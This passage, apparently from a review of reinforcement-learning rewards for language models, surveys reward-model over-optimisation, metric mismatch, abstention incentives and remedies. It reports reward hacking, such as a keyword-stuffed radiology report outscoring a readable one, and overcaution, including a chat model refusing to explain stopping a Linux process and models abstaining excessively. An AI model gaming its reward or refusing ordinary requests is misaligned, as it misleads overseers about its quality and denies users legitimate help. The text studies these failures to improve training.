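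They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

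where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes about 2.7 times that distance to lose all its gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

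They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise, and the eventual decline, governed by $\beta$, mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training against the proxy, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

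The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so these curves leave out any difference between its preferences and theirs. F1 also differs from these proxies because it is a fixed formula with no training data to stray from. It can still mislead on unusual answers, but nobody seems to have measured a similar curve for it.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results too, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

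Aouad and colleagues asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data set a limit because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the model learns nothing about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant response among those, which grows very slowly with their number. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

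Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score. But $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows the square root. The researchers did not use human preferences or train a language model against the proxy.

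In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the wider problem objective mismatch. Training from human feedback involves a reward model, the language model's training and a final evaluation, and developers often assume that success in one carries over to the others. Reward models typically agree with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time. As an example of what can go wrong, they mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

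They also point out that next-word likelihood is mismatched with most evaluations, but that developers seldom read it as a direct measure of quality, whereas they do read a reward that way. Likewise, a rising F1 reward looks like progress because F1 is also the benchmark score, while nobody would take a lower cross-entropy as proof of better answers. Their position paper has no experiments, so it identifies where to look for a mismatch but doesn't measure its size.

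### When a more valid metric trains worse

These failures suggest choosing a reward that is closer to what people want, but such a reward can be harder to train on. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write reports on chest X-rays. They considered three rewards:

- BLEU-4 measures overlap in sequences of up to four words with a radiologist's report.
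- CheXpert F1 compares which of 14 diagnostic categories each report mentions as present.
- RadGraph F1 compares clinical terms and the relations between them.

The two clinical scores seem better suited to the task, but training collapsed early whenever Guo and colleagues used one of them, CheXpert F1, as the reward. They attribute this to the score's high variance among reports sampled for the same X-ray. Variance is probably only part of the explanation, because their algorithm, a version of GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A large spread would matter mainly if much of it came from chance, for example if changing one phrase altered a diagnostic label.

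RadGraph F1 was more stable but easy to exploit. In one example, a readable report scored 0.50, and a string of repeated keywords beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75. BLEU-4 gave them 0.167 and 0.029. The next table compares the results of training on the two rewards:

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 reward | 0.123 | 0.480 |
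| BLEU-4 reward | 0.143 | 0.506 |

Training on word overlap therefore improved diagnostic accuracy more than training on a clinical score did. Before this stage, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a sampled report was better or worse than its group's average, so training on BLEU-4 usually moved the model in a clinically useful direction. The result may depend on the starting model, which had already trained on radiologists' reports and on hints from a disease classifier. The scores in the table are all automatic and do not show which reports a radiologist would prefer.

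### Guessing under exact match

Under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ therefore earns $p$ on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing never costs anything. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. Guessing pays only if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the confidence at which answering breaks even with abstaining is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3 and 90% when it loses 9. F1 encourages guessing more than exact match does because wrong answers can earn partial credit. If that credit averages 0.2 points, the break-even confidence for a 1-point penalty falls from 50% to 44%.

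SQuAD 2.0 corrects this only in part. Abstaining earns full marks if the passage has no answer and 0 otherwise, even when the model can't tell which span is right. If a model gives its best span a probability of 0.3 and "no answer" 0.2, with the rest spread over other spans, it maximises expected exact match by giving the best span, although that answer is probably wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading answers only as right or wrong helps to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods. They trace the problem first to likelihood training on text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give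 no credit for "I don't know". Adding search does not change the incentive, because when a search fails, guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also examines the effect of accuracy scoring.

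*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct at the lower threshold and fewer than 90% at the higher one. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a separate test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

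Moon's own experiments show that a model can abstain more without following the rule, and that stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough, at least for small models. The experiments used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, one model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

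The penalty can instead be built into the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for answering "I don't know" to mathematics problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Moon also cites less encouraging findings that models trained with a threshold in the prompt hardly responded to it, and that training with an option to abstain could make a model always abstain.

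Search agents would be at particular risk of always abstaining. If only 4.5% of an agent's early attempts are correct, any reward above 0.045 for abstaining is more than the agent can expect from trying, and it may never learn to search. A developer could add the reward for abstaining later, once the agent often succeeds. The penalty for not answering, which stabilised the PPO runs, has the opposite effect because it makes even a hopeless guess better than abstaining.

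Another approach asks the model to state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. Someone else can then choose a threshold for each use, instead of one fixed penalty applying to all uses.

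### Remedies

The most direct evidence from human ratings supports combining the reward with likelihood. In the summarisation experiment, the mixed loss scored 2.2 ROUGE-L points lower than the reward alone but raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04. Likelihood training favours text that resembles human writing, so it discourages fragments. It would help less with a model that extracts answer spans, because those spans are already human text, although DCN+ needed the likelihood term to learn at all.

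Developers can also limit what the reward controls. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose which sentences of an article to rewrite. In a test on 100 articles, people rated its summaries better than an earlier model's on relevance and readability. The two systems differed in other ways, so the test shows only that a system trained with a reward can still produce readable text.

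The evidence on limiting drift from the starting model is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Guo and colleagues found the penalty essential, because without it the rewards fell towards zero early in training. Their best model without the penalty had a CheXpert F1 of 0.463, below the 0.474 from before reinforcement learning. A penalty may therefore prevent a breakdown in training without making the reward more accurate.

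A small KL budget does not guarantee protection against over-optimisation either. The 2024 study of direct preference training found that models with a smaller budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Using several metrics makes it harder to exploit the flaws of any one. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with two other rewards, one for including the most important words and one for whether the summary follows logically. The combination beat ROUGE alone on all four automatic metrics. Human raters compared the result only with an earlier model, so the study does not show that people would notice the difference between the combined reward and ROUGE alone. Averaging several reward models can also help, but according to the title of a paper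 cited by Aouad and colleagues, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A metric that works poorly as a reward can still be useful for choosing when to stop. Guo and colleagues rejected RadGraph F1 as a reward but included it in the validation score they used to pick their best checkpoint. Every three epochs, they reset the model to that checkpoint. Without the resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps.

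Human checks are the only remedy here that directly measures the gap between metric and quality. BLEU and ROUGE were rising, so researchers could not have found the problems in translation and summarisation from those scores alone. Because of their human ratings, Google's researchers left reward training out of their experiments on production data. People can also supply new preference labels as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the fitted curve holds in every round, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. This reduces the eventual decline but not the loss from noise.

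Using human raters to compare an F1-trained model with another model would be affordable. Suppose raters accept one model's answer but not the other's on 10% of questions. With 4,000 questions, a one-point difference in acceptance rate would then be about two standard errors. Raters would need to see only the questions on which the models gave different answers, which would be 800 if the models differed on a fifth of them.
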